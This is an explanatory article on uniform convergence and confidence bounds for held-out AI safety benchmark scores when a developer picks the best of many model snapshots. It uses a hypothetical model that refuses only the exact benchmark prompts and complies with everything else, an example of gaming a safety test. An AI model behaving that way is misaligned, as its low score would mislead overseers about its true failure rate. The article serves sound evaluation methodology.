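# Uniform convergence and held-out safety benchmark scores after model selection

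## What does a held-out safety score estimate?

A safety benchmark is a collection of test prompts that developers use to measure how often a language model responds unsafely. The score, usually a single percentage, comes from a few hundred prompts but is used to estimate how the model behaves on the far larger number of prompts outside the benchmark, so it has a margin of error. This margin is easy to calculate for one model and one test. It is harder to calculate when a developer tests many versions of a model on the same prompts and releases the one with the best score, because that score may be partly due to luck. Uniform convergence, an idea from statistical learning theory (the mathematics of inferring future performance from finite data), is the standard tool for this harder case. It starts from the margin for a single model and limits the gap between score and true failure rate for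 every model in a set at once.

### Loss, risk and sampling

A refusal benchmark consists of requests that a model should turn down, such as a request for instructions for building a weapon. The tester sends each prompt to the model, and a grader (a person or a second model) judges the response. The *loss* is a number from 0 to 1 for one response to one prompt. Here it is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. The *empirical risk* is the average loss over the benchmark's prompts. It is the benchmark score written as a failure rate, so lower is better. A model that gives 10 unsafe responses to 500 prompts has an empirical risk of 2%.

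The *true risk*, or true failure rate, is the expected loss on a new prompt from the distribution that the benchmark samples. In symbols, if $f$ is the model, $X_1,\dots,X_n$ are the prompts and $\ell(f,X)$ is the loss on prompt $X$, then

$$\hat R_n(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(f,X_i),\qquad R(f)=\mathbb E\,[\ell(f,X)].$$

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the expectation is over both the prompt and the response. Nobody observes $R(f)$ directly, so the tester infers it from $\hat R_n(f)$.

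Both quantities depend on choices the tester makes. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a stricter grader raises the true risk without any change in the model. So does a change in the unit of counting. Kaur's example is the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 held-out prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but reported only the number of prompts with harmful responses. The failure rate per response, which is the rate a user would encounter, can't be calculated from the published figures.

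A *held-out set* is a set of prompts that played no part in building the model under test. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) describes machine learning as depending on one simple trick, which is to split the data into training and test sets, allow anything on the training set, and rank the resulting models on the test set. The split is needed because a model trained on the benchmark's prompts may have learned to refuse those and little else.

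The definition of true risk also assumes a distribution, but benchmark prompts are rarely sampled from one. People write or collect them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, handles this by assuming that the questions are random draws from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population of similar questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, separates a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. True risk concerns the latter, for which the intervals are larger because they account for chance in the choice of questions. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the fixed questions without differing clearly on the wider universe.

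The draws must also be independent, meaning that knowing one prompt doesn't help predict the next. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls this the only unverifiable assumption in the theory, and it is often doubtful for safety benchmarks. Writers tend to produce prompts in families, from a template and its paraphrases, and a model that fails on one prompt in a family will often fail on the others. Under a standard correction that Kaur applies, 500 prompts in families of ten, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, would carry about as much information as 263 independent prompts (500 divided by 1.9). The effect can be larger. On DROP, a reading test with many questions on each passage, Miller found that the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in a score) for Anthropic models was about three times as large once the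 calculation allowed for the grouping.

### Near the true rate, or safe in use

When a developer reports a low score, it is easy to confuse the claim that the score is near the true failure rate on prompts of this kind with the claim that the model is safe in use. Statistics can support the first claim, given the assumptions above, but cannot establish the second without substantial additional evidence.

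Suppose a tester knew that a model's true risk was exactly 0.5%. A million requests of the same kind as the benchmark's would produce about 5,000 unsafe responses, and whether that is tolerable depends on what those responses contain. The loss counts a mildly improper joke and a working recipe for a poison both as 1. Users may also send prompts quite different from the benchmark's, in which case the true risk as defined here is the wrong quantity to know. The bounds below concern only the true risk.

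### The guarantee for one fixed model

The running example is a developer who has a refusal benchmark of 500 prompts, about the size of AdvBench, a widely cited public set of 520. The developer also has 200 candidate *snapshots*, versions of one model saved at different points in training, and wants to make claims at 95% confidence. For now, suppose the developer decided before any testing to release the last snapshot and scores only that one.

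The basic tool is an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. For a model fixed before the prompts are drawn, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\left|\hat R_n(f)-R(f)\right|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The left side is the gap between the score and the true failure rate. On the right, $n$ is the number of prompts and $\delta$ is the chance the developer accepts of drawing a sample for which the bound fails, here 0.05. The natural logarithm contains a 2 because the score can be too high or too low. With $n=500$ the logarithm is $\ln 40\approx 3.69$, and the margin is $\sqrt{3.69/1000}\approx 0.061$, or 6.1 percentage points. A developer who cares only whether the score understates the failure rate may replace the 2 with a 1, which reduces the margin to 5.5 points.

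The 95% describes how the procedure performs over repeated tests. If many testers each drew 500 fresh prompts from the same distribution and scored this snapshot, at most one in twenty would get a score more than 6.1 points from the true value. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that this particular model's failure rate lies in a given range. That claim would need a prior belief about the rate, and the inequality uses none.

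A margin of 6.1 points is wide for a safety score. If the last snapshot fails on 10 of the 500 prompts, its score is 2%, but under Hoeffding's inequality its true rate could be as high as 8.1%. The margin is wide because the inequality applies the same one to every model, whatever its score, so it has to cover the worst case. *Some uses of the binomial distribution* (Hsu, 2023) explains that the number of errors on $n$ independent examples follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. For a true rate $R$, the standard deviation of the measured error rate is $\sqrt{R(1-R)/n}$. With 500 prompts, this is 2.2 points when the true rate is 50%, but only 0.4 points when it is 1%.

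Using the binomial distribution therefore gives much tighter bounds when the failure rate is near zero. The exact upper bound (Clopper and Pearson, 1934) is the largest true rate at which a result as good as the observed one would have probability $\delta$. A two-sided interval uses $\delta/2$ at each end. For ten failures in 500, the exact interval is about 1.0% to 3.6%, compared with 0 to 8.1% from Hoeffding's inequality. For the 4 failures in 328 on the Claude 2 card, Kaur computes an exact interval of 0.33% to 3.09%.

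Hoeffding's inequality is still useful in the theory because it holds when a grader awards partial marks between 0 and 1, which the binomial formula does not cover. Its dependence on $\delta$ is also simple enough that we can easily see how much testing more models loosens the bound.

### When no failures appear

The case that developers most like to report is a clean sheet. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance that a fixed model passes one prompt is $1-p$, and the chance that it passes all $n$ independent prompts is $(1-p)^n$. The exact bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance has fallen to $\delta$:

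$$(1-p)^n=\delta\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-\delta^{1/n}\;\le\;\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

The last step uses the inequality $1-p \le e^{-p}$. At 95% confidence, $\ln(1/0.05)=\ln 20\approx 2.996$, which rounds to 3 and gives the bound $3/n$, known as the *rule of three*. It entered medicine through a 1983 paper by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons who were claiming zero deaths from new keyhole operations to use it. They recommend it for more than 30 cases. At 30 cases, the rule gives 10% and the exact formula gives 9.5%.

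If the last snapshot passes all 500 prompts, the data support a true failure rate of at most 0.6%. The table gives both bounds for other benchmark sizes.

| Independent prompts | Hoeffding margin, either side | Upper bound after zero failures |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.6 points | 2.95% |
| 500 | 6.1 points | 0.60% |
| 2,100 | 3.0 points | 0.14% |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points | 0.03% |

Halving the Hoeffding margin takes four times as many prompts, while halving the bound for a test with no failures takes only twice as many, though that is still a lot when failures are rare. Kaur calculates that a model with a true failure rate of one in a hundred would get through 520 prompts without a failure only 0.5% of the time, while a model with a rate of one in a thousand would do so 59.4% of the time. Passing all 520 prompts is therefore good evidence against the higher rate but hardly any against the lower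 one. It also can't show that the true rate is above zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the exact interval to sampled model outputs, and the lower limit was zero where none of the samples was harmful.

Many reports use a different formula, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which assumes that the score follows a bell curve. With zero failures, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a point, even though 500 passes don't prove that the model never fails. Langford objected to this in 2005, and Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) renewed the objection for language models in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. In their simulations, nominal 95% intervals of this type contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. They also find the exact interval wider than necessary and prefer approximations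 whose coverage is closer to 95% on average. For a safety claim, the extra width seems worth accepting, because the exact interval contains the true failure rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. Their main simulation also drew true rates evenly between 0 and 1, whereas refusal benchmarks mostly concern rates close to 0.

### Where the proof needs a model that does not depend on the prompts

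The proof of Hoeffding's inequality is short, and its first line uses the condition that the model is fixed in advance. Let $Z_i=\ell(f,X_i)$ be the loss on prompt $i$.

1. Because the choice of $f$ did not depend on the prompts, drawing the prompts independently makes the losses $Z_1,\dots,Z_n$ independent too, and each has expected value exactly $R(f)$.
2. Pick any $\lambda>0$. Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity exceeds a level $a$ with probability at most its mean divided by $a$) gives
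$$P\big(\hat R_n(f)-R(f)\ge\varepsilon\big)\le e^{-\lambda n\varepsilon}\;\mathbb E\Big[e^{\lambda\sum_i (Z_i-R(f))}\Big].$$
3. Since the losses are independent, the expectation on the right splits into a product of $n$ separate expectations, one for each prompt.
4. A lemma of Hoeffding's shows that each factor is at most $e^{\lambda^2/8}$, because $Z_i$ lies between 0 and 1 and has mean $R(f)$.
5. The bound is now $e^{-\lambda n\varepsilon+n\lambda^2/8}$. It is smallest at $\lambda=4\varepsilon$, where it equals $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$.
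6. The same argument covers errors in the other direction. The chance of either error is at most the sum, $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$, and setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the margin.

Steps 3 and 4 rely on step 1. So does the rule of three, because multiplying $1-p$ by itself $n$ times requires each benchmark prompt to be as likely as a new one to make the model fail.

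The first step can fail when the benchmark prompts have shaped the model. Suppose a model refuses the 500 benchmark prompts, word for word, and complies with every other request. Its score is a perfect 0%, but its true risk is close to 100%. Because the prompts shaped the model, its loss on each of them is certain to be 0, so the expected value of $Z_i$ is no longer $R(f)$. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, offers a useful test for this dependence, which is to ask whether the procedure would still have produced the same model if one test example had been swapped for a fresh one. It would for a snapshot that the developer named in advance, but not for the model that refuses only the benchmark prompts.

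A held-out safety score can be biased even when nobody trained on the prompts. If the developer scores all 200 snapshots and releases the one with the lowest failure rate, a different set of 500 prompts might have led to the release of a different snapshot. The benchmark is still held out in the ordinary sense, but the choice of model now depends on it. Seldin warns that whether the estimate is unbiased depends on how people use the data, not on whether they call it a test set.

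By Hoeffding's inequality, for any one of the 200 snapshots, at most 5% of the possible 500-prompt benchmarks would give a score more than 6.1 points from the truth. But different benchmarks can give errors this large for different snapshots, so the single-model bound puts no useful limit on the chance that the 500 prompts actually used give such an error for at least one of the 200.

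## What does uniform convergence guarantee?

By the law of large numbers, the score of any one model fixed in advance approaches its true failure rate as the number of prompts grows. This guarantee does not extend to a model selected by its score, because the number of prompts needed for an accurate score can differ from model to model. In a rich enough class, some model will have a misleading score however many prompts the tester draws, and a developer who picks the model with the lowest score may well pick that one.

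The model that refuses only the benchmark prompts is an extreme example. For every finite list of prompts $A$, let $f_A$ be the model that refuses the prompts in $A$, word for word, and complies with every other request. Suppose that requests vary so much that any particular wording has probability zero. Then each $f_A$ has a true risk of 1 and also scores 1 on newly drawn prompts, so the law of large numbers holds for every model in this class with no error. But whichever $n$ prompts the tester draws, the class contains the model whose list is exactly those prompts, and its score is 0. A developer who picks the model with the lowest score therefore gets a gap of 100 percentage points between score and true risk, whether the benchmark has 500 prompts or 5 million.

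In *Statistical Learning Theory*, von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008) trace such failures to the class of functions a program can choose from, so they discuss restricting that class as the remedy.

### The largest gap in a class

Bernoulli's theorem, the oldest law of large numbers, concerns the frequency of a single event. In *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (1971), Vapnik and Chervonenkis asked when the frequencies of a general class of events are all close to their probabilities on the same sample. For a safety benchmark, each model corresponds to one event (the model fails on a random prompt), and the model's score is the frequency of that event.

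Their approach was to study the largest gap in the class. For a model class $\mathcal F$, the *supremum deviation* is

$$\Delta_n(\mathcal F)=\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\left|\hat R_n(f)-R(f)\right|.$$

The supremum is the smallest number that no model's gap exceeds, which for a finite class is the largest gap. *Uniform convergence* means that for every $\varepsilon>0$, the probability that $\Delta_n(\mathcal F)$ exceeds $\varepsilon$ tends to zero as $n$ grows.

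Now let $\hat f$ be the model that the developer selects from $\mathcal F$. Then

$$\left|\hat R_n(\hat f)-R(\hat f)\right|\le\Delta_n(\mathcal F).$$

The gap of one member can't be larger than the largest gap in the class, however the developer chose that member. This step involves no probability. The developer may take the model with the lowest score, or the lowest score among the models that customers like. The inequality would hold even if someone who knew all the true failure rates chose the model whose score most understated its true failure rate. So if a bound on the supremum deviation holds, it also applies to any model selected from the class, even when the selection rule uses the scores.

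With a 95% guarantee on the supremum deviation, at most 5% of possible benchmarks are misleading about even one model in the class. The developer could publish every model's score with the same margin, and the chance that even one score is off by more than the margin would still be at most 5%. Separate 95% guarantees for each model would not ensure this.

A small supremum deviation also means that picking the lowest score is a sensible way to choose. Let $\hat f$ be the model with the lowest score and $f^*$ the model with the lowest true risk. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf use the following chain of inequalities, written here with $\Delta_n$ for $\Delta_n(\mathcal F)$:

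$$R(\hat f)\;\le\;\hat R_n(\hat f)+\Delta_n\;\le\;\hat R_n(f^*)+\Delta_n\;\le\;R(f^*)+2\Delta_n.$$

The outer steps follow from the definition of $\Delta_n$, and the middle step holds because no model scores lower than $\hat f$. The selected model is therefore at most $2\Delta_n$ worse than the best model in the class.

### The proof for a finite class

Suppose the class is a list of $N$ models, $f_1,\dots,f_N$, that the developer fixed before anyone drew the prompts. The proof combines Hoeffding's inequality with the *union bound*, the fact that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities.

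1. Choose a gap $\varepsilon$. Since $f_j$ does not depend on the prompts, Hoeffding's inequality applies to it, and the chance that its score is off by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$.
2. The supremum deviation is at least $\varepsilon$ exactly when the score of at least one of the $N$ models is off by $\varepsilon$ or more.
3. By the union bound,
$$P\big(\Delta_n(\mathcal F)\ge\varepsilon\big)\;\le\;\sum_{j=1}^{N}P\big(|\hat R_n(f_j)-R(f_j)|\ge\varepsilon\big)\;\le\;2N e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$
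4. Setting the right side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every model on the list satisfies
$$\left|\hat R_n(f_j)-R(f_j)\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This margin differs from the margin for a single model only by the factor $N$ inside the logarithm, so it grows slowly as more models are compared. For 200 snapshots and 500 prompts, it grows from 6.1 to 9.5 percentage points. At 95% confidence and a margin of 10 points, 500 prompts are enough to compare about 550 models, and 5,000 are enough for about $7\times10^{41}$.

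The union bound holds whether or not the models err independently. Snapshots of one model tend to fail on the same prompts, so a benchmark that is misleading about one snapshot will often be misleading about its neighbours too. The sum in step 3 counts such a benchmark several times, which makes the bound looser than necessary.

The rule of three for a test without failures also extends to a list of $N$ models. A model whose true failure rate is above $\varepsilon$ passes all $n$ prompts with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n\le e^{-n\varepsilon}$. By the union bound, the probability that at least one such model on the list passes them all is at most $Ne^{-n\varepsilon}$. Setting this bound equal to $\delta$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every model that passes all $n$ prompts has a true failure rate of at most $\ln(N/\delta)/n$.

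### The first uniform law

Developers also choose from infinite classes, for example when they tune a number. Consider a filter that gives each request a danger rating between 0 and 1 and blocks it if the rating is at least $t$. The model behind the filter complies with everything that gets through. Each value of $t$ gives a different system, $f_t$. On a refusal benchmark the filter should block every prompt, so the loss is 1 when the rating is below $t$. Setting $t=0$ would block everything, including harmless requests, so the developer looks at several scores and settles on a compromise. There are infinitely many candidates, so the bound above gives no margin.

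The true risk of $f_t$ is the probability that a new prompt has a rating below $t$, and its empirical risk is the share of benchmark prompts with ratings below $t$. Plotted against $t$, these are two rising curves, and the largest vertical gap between them is the supremum deviation over all thresholds. In 1933 Valery Glivenko and Francesco Cantelli proved that such a gap shrinks to zero with probability 1 as the sample grows. The *Glivenko–Cantelli theorem* was the first uniform law of large numbers.

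The proof replaces the infinite class with a finite one. If the true curve has no jumps, there are thresholds $t_1<\dots<t_{k-1}$ at which it takes the values $1/k,2/k,\dots,(k-1)/k$. Because there are finitely many of these thresholds, the ordinary law of large numbers makes the gap small at all of them together. Any other threshold $t$ lies between two neighbours. Both curves rise from left to right, and the true curve rises by only $1/k$ between neighbours, so the gap at $t$ is at most $1/k$ more than the largest gap at the chosen thresholds. With 500 prompts and $k=100$, the finite-class bound gives a margin of 9.1 points at the 99 chosen thresholds. Adding one point for the spaces between them gives a margin of 10.1 points for every threshold.

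Aryeh Dvoretzky, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved a sharper bound on the same gap in 1956, and Pascal Massart found the best constant in 1990. With it, the chance that the largest gap over all thresholds exceeds $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$, which is Hoeffding's bound for one model. The developer can therefore tune the threshold on the 500 benchmark prompts and still claim a margin of 6.1 points. This shows that the number of models in a class is a poor measure of how far selection can mislead.

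### Counting patterns instead of models

A better measure is the number of different pass-and-fail patterns the class can produce on the benchmark. Two models that fail on exactly the same prompts have the same score, so they count as one. Vapnik and Chervonenkis defined the *growth function* $\Pi_{\mathcal F}(n)$ as the largest number of these patterns that the class can produce on any $n$ prompts. Each prompt has two possible results, so the growth function is at most $2^n$.

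Suppose a filter refuses every prompt whose danger rating is at or above a threshold, and three prompts are rated 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. If 1 marks a failure (the prompt gets through) and 0 marks a pass, the filter produces the patterns 000, 100, 110 and 111 as the threshold rises. It can't produce 010, because any threshold that lets through the prompt rated 0.5 also lets through the one rated 0.2. The class therefore produces only four of the eight possible patterns, even though it contains infinitely many thresholds. On $n$ prompts it produces at most $n+1$ patterns, compared with $2^n$ for the class of models that each refuse a memorised list.

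The *Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension*, or VC dimension, summarises the growth function in one number. A class *shatters* a set of prompts if it can produce every possible pattern on them, and the VC dimension $d$ is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Thresholds shatter a single prompt, since the filter can either block it or let it through. They never shatter two, because no threshold blocks the lower-rated prompt and lets through the higher-rated one, so their VC dimension is 1. A filter that blocks only ratings inside an adjustable interval has a VC dimension of 2. The dimension equals the number of adjustable parameters in these two cases, but not in general. A filter that blocks a request with rating $x$ whenever $\sin(\theta x)$ is positive has one parameter, $\theta$, but an infinite VC dimension. For a finite list of $N$ models, $d$ is at most $\log_2 N$, because shattering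 $d$ prompts takes at least $2^d$ models.

*Sauer's lemma* shows why the VC dimension is so useful. If it is finite, then for $n\ge d$

$$\Pi_{\mathcal F}(n)\;\le\;\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{n}{i}\;\le\;\left(\frac{en}{d}\right)^{d}.$$

The growth function equals $2^n$ up to $n=d$, but beyond that it grows no faster than a power of $n$. A class with a VC dimension of 10 can produce at most about $10^{24}$ patterns on 1,000 prompts, out of roughly $10^{301}$ possible patterns. Norbert Sauer and Saharon Shelah each published this lemma in 1972. Vapnik and Chervonenkis had already proved a slightly weaker version. For thresholds, their version gives a bound of $n^2+1$ patterns, while Sauer's gives the exact number, $n+1$.

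The proof is by induction on the number of prompts. Suppose we remove the last prompt and look at the patterns on the other $n-1$. Let $a$ be the number of these patterns that extend to the last prompt in only one way, as a pass or as a failure, and let $b$ be the number that extend in both ways. There are then $a+2b = (a+b)+b$ patterns on all $n$ prompts. The $a+b$ patterns on $n-1$ prompts come from a class of VC dimension at most $d$. The $b$ patterns that extend both ways can't shatter $d$ prompts, because adding the last prompt would make $d+1$ shattered prompts, so their VC dimension is at most $d-1$. The largest possible number of patterns thus satisfies the same rule as Pascal's triangle, where each entry is the sum of two entries in the row above, and the sum of binomial coefficients follows.

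### From patterns to a bound

We cannot directly replace $N$ with $\Pi_{\mathcal F}(n)$ in the finite-class bound, because two models with the same results on the benchmark can have different true risks. The number of patterns on the benchmark therefore does not limit the number of different gaps. Vapnik and Chervonenkis got round the problem with a second, imaginary set of $n$ prompts, which later writers named the *ghost sample*. The technique is known as *symmetrisation* because it treats the two sets alike.

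1. Suppose that on the real benchmark some model's score is more than $\varepsilon$ from its true risk. The ghost sample is independent of the real benchmark, so it acts as a fresh test of that model. If $n\ge2/\varepsilon^2$, the model's score on the ghost sample is within $\varepsilon/2$ of its true risk with probability at least one half, and then its two scores differ by at least $\varepsilon/2$. The chance of a large supremum deviation is therefore at most twice the chance that some model's two scores differ by at least $\varepsilon/2$.
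2. The difference between two scores depends only on the pattern of passes and failures on the combined $2n$ prompts. The class can produce at most $\Pi_{\mathcal F}(2n)$ patterns there.
3. All $2n$ prompts are independent draws from one distribution, so we may shuffle them and deal them at random into two halves. For one fixed pattern, the chance that the failure rates in the two halves differ by at least $\varepsilon/2$ is at most $2e^{-n\varepsilon^2/8}$.
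4. The union bound over the patterns, with the factor of two from step 1, gives
$$P\big(\Delta_n(\mathcal F)>\varepsilon\big)\;\le\;4\,\Pi_{\mathcal F}(2n)\,e^{-n\varepsilon^2/8}.$$

If the VC dimension is finite, the growth function increases like a power of $n$ while the exponential term shrinks much faster, so the right side tends to zero whatever the distribution of prompts. Later work showed that to bring the supremum deviation below $\varepsilon$ for every distribution, the tester needs a number of prompts proportional to $(d+\ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$, and that no proof can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

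Because the 1971 inequality is so general, its margins are wide at realistic sample sizes. For the filter with 500 prompts, it gives a margin of 42.5 points, although the sharper threshold result shows that 6.1 points is enough. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf note that many versions of the inequality exist, with different constants. They add that the VC dimension does not depend on the distribution, so bounds based on it must hold for the worst one and are often loose.

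### Rademacher complexity

*Rademacher complexity* measures capacity on the distribution that the benchmark actually samples. Toss a fair coin for each prompt, and let $\sigma_i$ be $+1$ for heads and $-1$ for tails. The complexity is

$$\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F)=\mathbb E\left[\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,\ell(f,X_i)\right],$$

where the average is over both the prompts and the coin tosses. The coins split the benchmark at random into two parts, and the sum is a model's failures on the heads minus its failures on the tails. The supremum picks the model whose failures happen to fit the coins best. For a single fixed model the complexity is zero, since failures are equally likely to land on either side. If a class can produce every pattern, some model fails on all the heads and none of the tails, and the complexity is one half. The definition also works when a grader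 gives partial marks, which the growth function doesn't allow.

Symmetrisation again gives the bound, this time only for the case that matters for safety, where the score is lower than the true risk.

1. A model's true risk is its average score over all possible ghost samples. The largest of several averages is at most the average of the largest values. So the expected value of $\sup_f\,(R(f)-\hat R_n(f))$ is at most the expected value of the largest amount by which a ghost score exceeds a real one.
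2. That difference is a sum over pairs, each with one ghost prompt and one real prompt. Swapping the two prompts in a pair reverses the sign of its term but leaves all the probabilities unchanged. We can therefore multiply each term by a random sign $\sigma_i$ without changing the expected value.
3. Splitting the sum into its ghost part and its real part gives at most $\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F)$ for each, or $2\,\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F)$ in total.
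4. Replacing one benchmark prompt changes the largest gap by at most $1/n$. McDiarmid's inequality, an extension of Hoeffding's to quantities that no single observation can change much, then limits how far the largest gap can rise above its expected value.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every model in the class therefore satisfies

$$R(f)\;\le\;\hat R_n(f)+2\,\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

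The last term is the one-sided Hoeffding margin for a single model, 5.5 points for 500 prompts, so the middle term accounts for the entire effect of selection. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) gives a proof of this kind in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step. It also gives sufficient conditions for taking suprema over uncountable classes, a technical point that Vapnik and Chervonenkis had handled with an assumption, but it does not change the classical bounds.

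We can calculate the middle term for the filter. If we order the prompts by danger rating, assuming no ties, any threshold fails on the first $k$ prompts for some $k$. The sum of signs is then the position of a random walk after $k$ steps, and the supremum is the highest point the walk reaches. Over 500 steps, that highest point averages about 17, which makes the complexity about 0.035. The table compares the resulting margin with the others at 95% confidence.

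| Guarantee for the filter | 500 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold fixed in advance (Hoeffding) | 6.1 points | 1.4 points |
| All thresholds, special inequality for thresholds | 6.1 points | 1.4 points |
| All thresholds, Rademacher complexity (one direction only) | 12.4 points | 2.8 points |
| All thresholds, growth function with the 1971 constants | 42.5 points | 10.7 points |

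Another advantage of Rademacher complexity is that a tester can estimate it from the benchmark itself. For 200 snapshots, the tester needs only the table of passes and failures and many rounds of simulated coin tosses. If all the snapshots failed on the same prompts, the estimate would be zero, whereas the union bound would not account for the overlap. *A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning* (2022) includes the standard result that such an estimate is usually close to the true complexity, though a bound that uses it needs a somewhat larger final term.

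General bounds can be very loose, but high capacity is a problem for the scores themselves as well as for the proofs. Vapnik and Chervonenkis found a necessary and sufficient condition for uniform convergence. It uses the base-2 logarithm of the number of patterns that the class produces on the prompts drawn, averaged over possible draws and divided by $n$. If this quantity tends to zero, uniform convergence holds. If it tends to a positive number, then for some fixed gap, the probability that at least one model's score is off by more than that gap tends to 1. Rademacher complexity also bounds the supremum deviation from below, apart from a small correction. *Deep learning* (2021) describes the supremum deviation as tightly concentrated around an average that is close to this complexity.

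These results concern the worst model in the class, which may not be the one the developer selected. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf report this as a common criticism of the approach, since ordinary learning methods don't seek out the worst function available. High capacity therefore removes the guarantee, but the selected model's score may still be accurate.

### What the developer must ensure

The guarantee requires the test prompts to be independent of one another, the model class to be fixed independently of them, and the class's capacity to be small relative to the number of prompts.

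Because the class is independent of the benchmark prompts, Hoeffding's inequality applies to each model on a finite list, and swapping real prompts for ghost prompts in the symmetrisation proofs leaves the class unchanged. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse the 500 benchmark prompts and then declares a class with that model as its only member. With $N=1$ the formula gives a margin of 6.1 points, but it doesn't apply because different prompts would have led to a different class, and the real gap may be close to 100 points. To check for independence, we can apply the swap test from the previous section to the class instead of the winner, and see whether one different test prompt could have changed the class. If the developer saved 200 snapshots without using the benchmark, a different prompt might change which snapshot wins but could not change the list. If the developer then builds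 a 201st snapshot to repair failures that the benchmark revealed, the final list depends on the prompts. A valid bound would have to cover every snapshot the developer might have built in response to other results.

The capacity condition compares $\ln N$, the VC dimension or the Rademacher complexity with the number of prompts. The class of all models that refuse a memorised list meets the independence condition, since anyone could define it before the draw. But it can produce every pattern of passes and failures on the prompts, so its Rademacher complexity is one half, and the middle term of the bound is 100 points. A developer can't avoid the independence condition by declaring an enormous class in advance, such as every model that a large network's weights could produce. The margin for a class of that size would normally be too wide to exclude any failure rate.

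## How much does choosing the best of a fixed list flatter the score?

Suppose the developer scores all 200 snapshots on the 500 prompts and releases the one with the lowest failure rate. This is *non-adaptive selection*, because the developer fixed the list of snapshots before scoring any of them on the benchmark. The supremum deviation bounds the gap between the winner's measured and true failure rates, but it doesn't give the typical size of that gap. On average, the winner's measured rate is lower than its true rate.

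### The winner's curse

Each snapshot's score is right on average. But a snapshot usually wins partly because it is good and partly because the prompts happened to suit it, and the second part won't recur on new prompts. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. If $\hat f$ is the snapshot with the lowest score, then

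$$\mathbb E[\hat R_n(\hat f)]\;\le\;\min_j R(f_j)\;\le\;\mathbb E[R(\hat f)].$$

The first inequality holds because, on every possible benchmark, the winning score is at most the score of any given snapshot, so its average is at most that snapshot's true risk. The second holds because the winner comes from the list, so its true risk can't be below the smallest on the list. The first inequality is strict whenever some other snapshot has a chance of scoring lower than the one with the smallest true risk.

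The bias is largest when the candidates are about equally good. Suppose $k$ snapshots have the same true failure rate $R$, so that each score has standard error $s=\sqrt{R(1-R)/n}$. Let $D_j=R-\hat R_n(f_j)$ be the amount by which the score understates snapshot $j$'s failure rate, and treat it as normally distributed.

1. For any $\lambda>0$, Jensen's inequality gives $e^{\lambda\,\mathbb E[\max_j D_j]}\le\mathbb E[e^{\lambda\max_j D_j}]$. The largest of $k$ positive numbers is at most their sum, so the right side is at most $\sum_j\mathbb E[e^{\lambda D_j}]$.
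2. For a normal error each term of the sum equals $e^{\lambda^2s^2/2}$. Taking logarithms gives $\mathbb E[\max_j D_j]\le \frac{\ln k}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda s^2}{2}$.
3. The right side is smallest at $\lambda=\sqrt{2\ln k}/s$, where it equals $s\sqrt{2\ln k}$.

This upper limit holds even if the snapshots' errors are related. It also holds for binomial scores if the true rate is at most 50%. If the errors are independent, the ratio of the actual bias to $s\sqrt{2\ln k}$ slowly approaches 1 as $k$ grows.

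Suppose that all 200 snapshots truly fail on 5% of prompts and err independently. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.05\times0.95/500}$, or 0.97 points, and $\sqrt{2\ln 200}\approx3.26$, so the formula puts the bias at 3.2 points and the best score at 1.8%. This somewhat overstates the bias, because the largest of 200 independent normal errors averages only 2.75 standard errors. An exact binomial calculation gives an average of 12.7 failures for the best snapshot, or 2.5%, which is half the true rate. With only ten snapshots, the bias would already be nearly 1.5 points, more than half the bias with 200.

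An ordinary confidence interval does not reveal this. A typical winner has 13 failures, for which the exact 95% interval runs from 1.4% to 4.4% and misses the true rate of 5%. The interval includes 5% only if the winner has at least 16 failures. That happens about 2% of the time, so the interval's actual coverage is far below the nominal 95%.

### Widening the bound for 200 snapshots

The union bound restores the guarantee by dividing the acceptable chance of error equally among the candidates, so each of the 200 snapshots gets $0.05/200=0.00025$. This widens Hoeffding's margin from 6.1 to 9.5 points ($\sqrt{\ln 8000/1000}\approx0.095$). If the selected snapshot has no failures, the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.6% to $\ln(4000)/500=8.29/500$, or 1.66%. The exact formula, $1-0.00025^{1/500}$, gives 1.65%.

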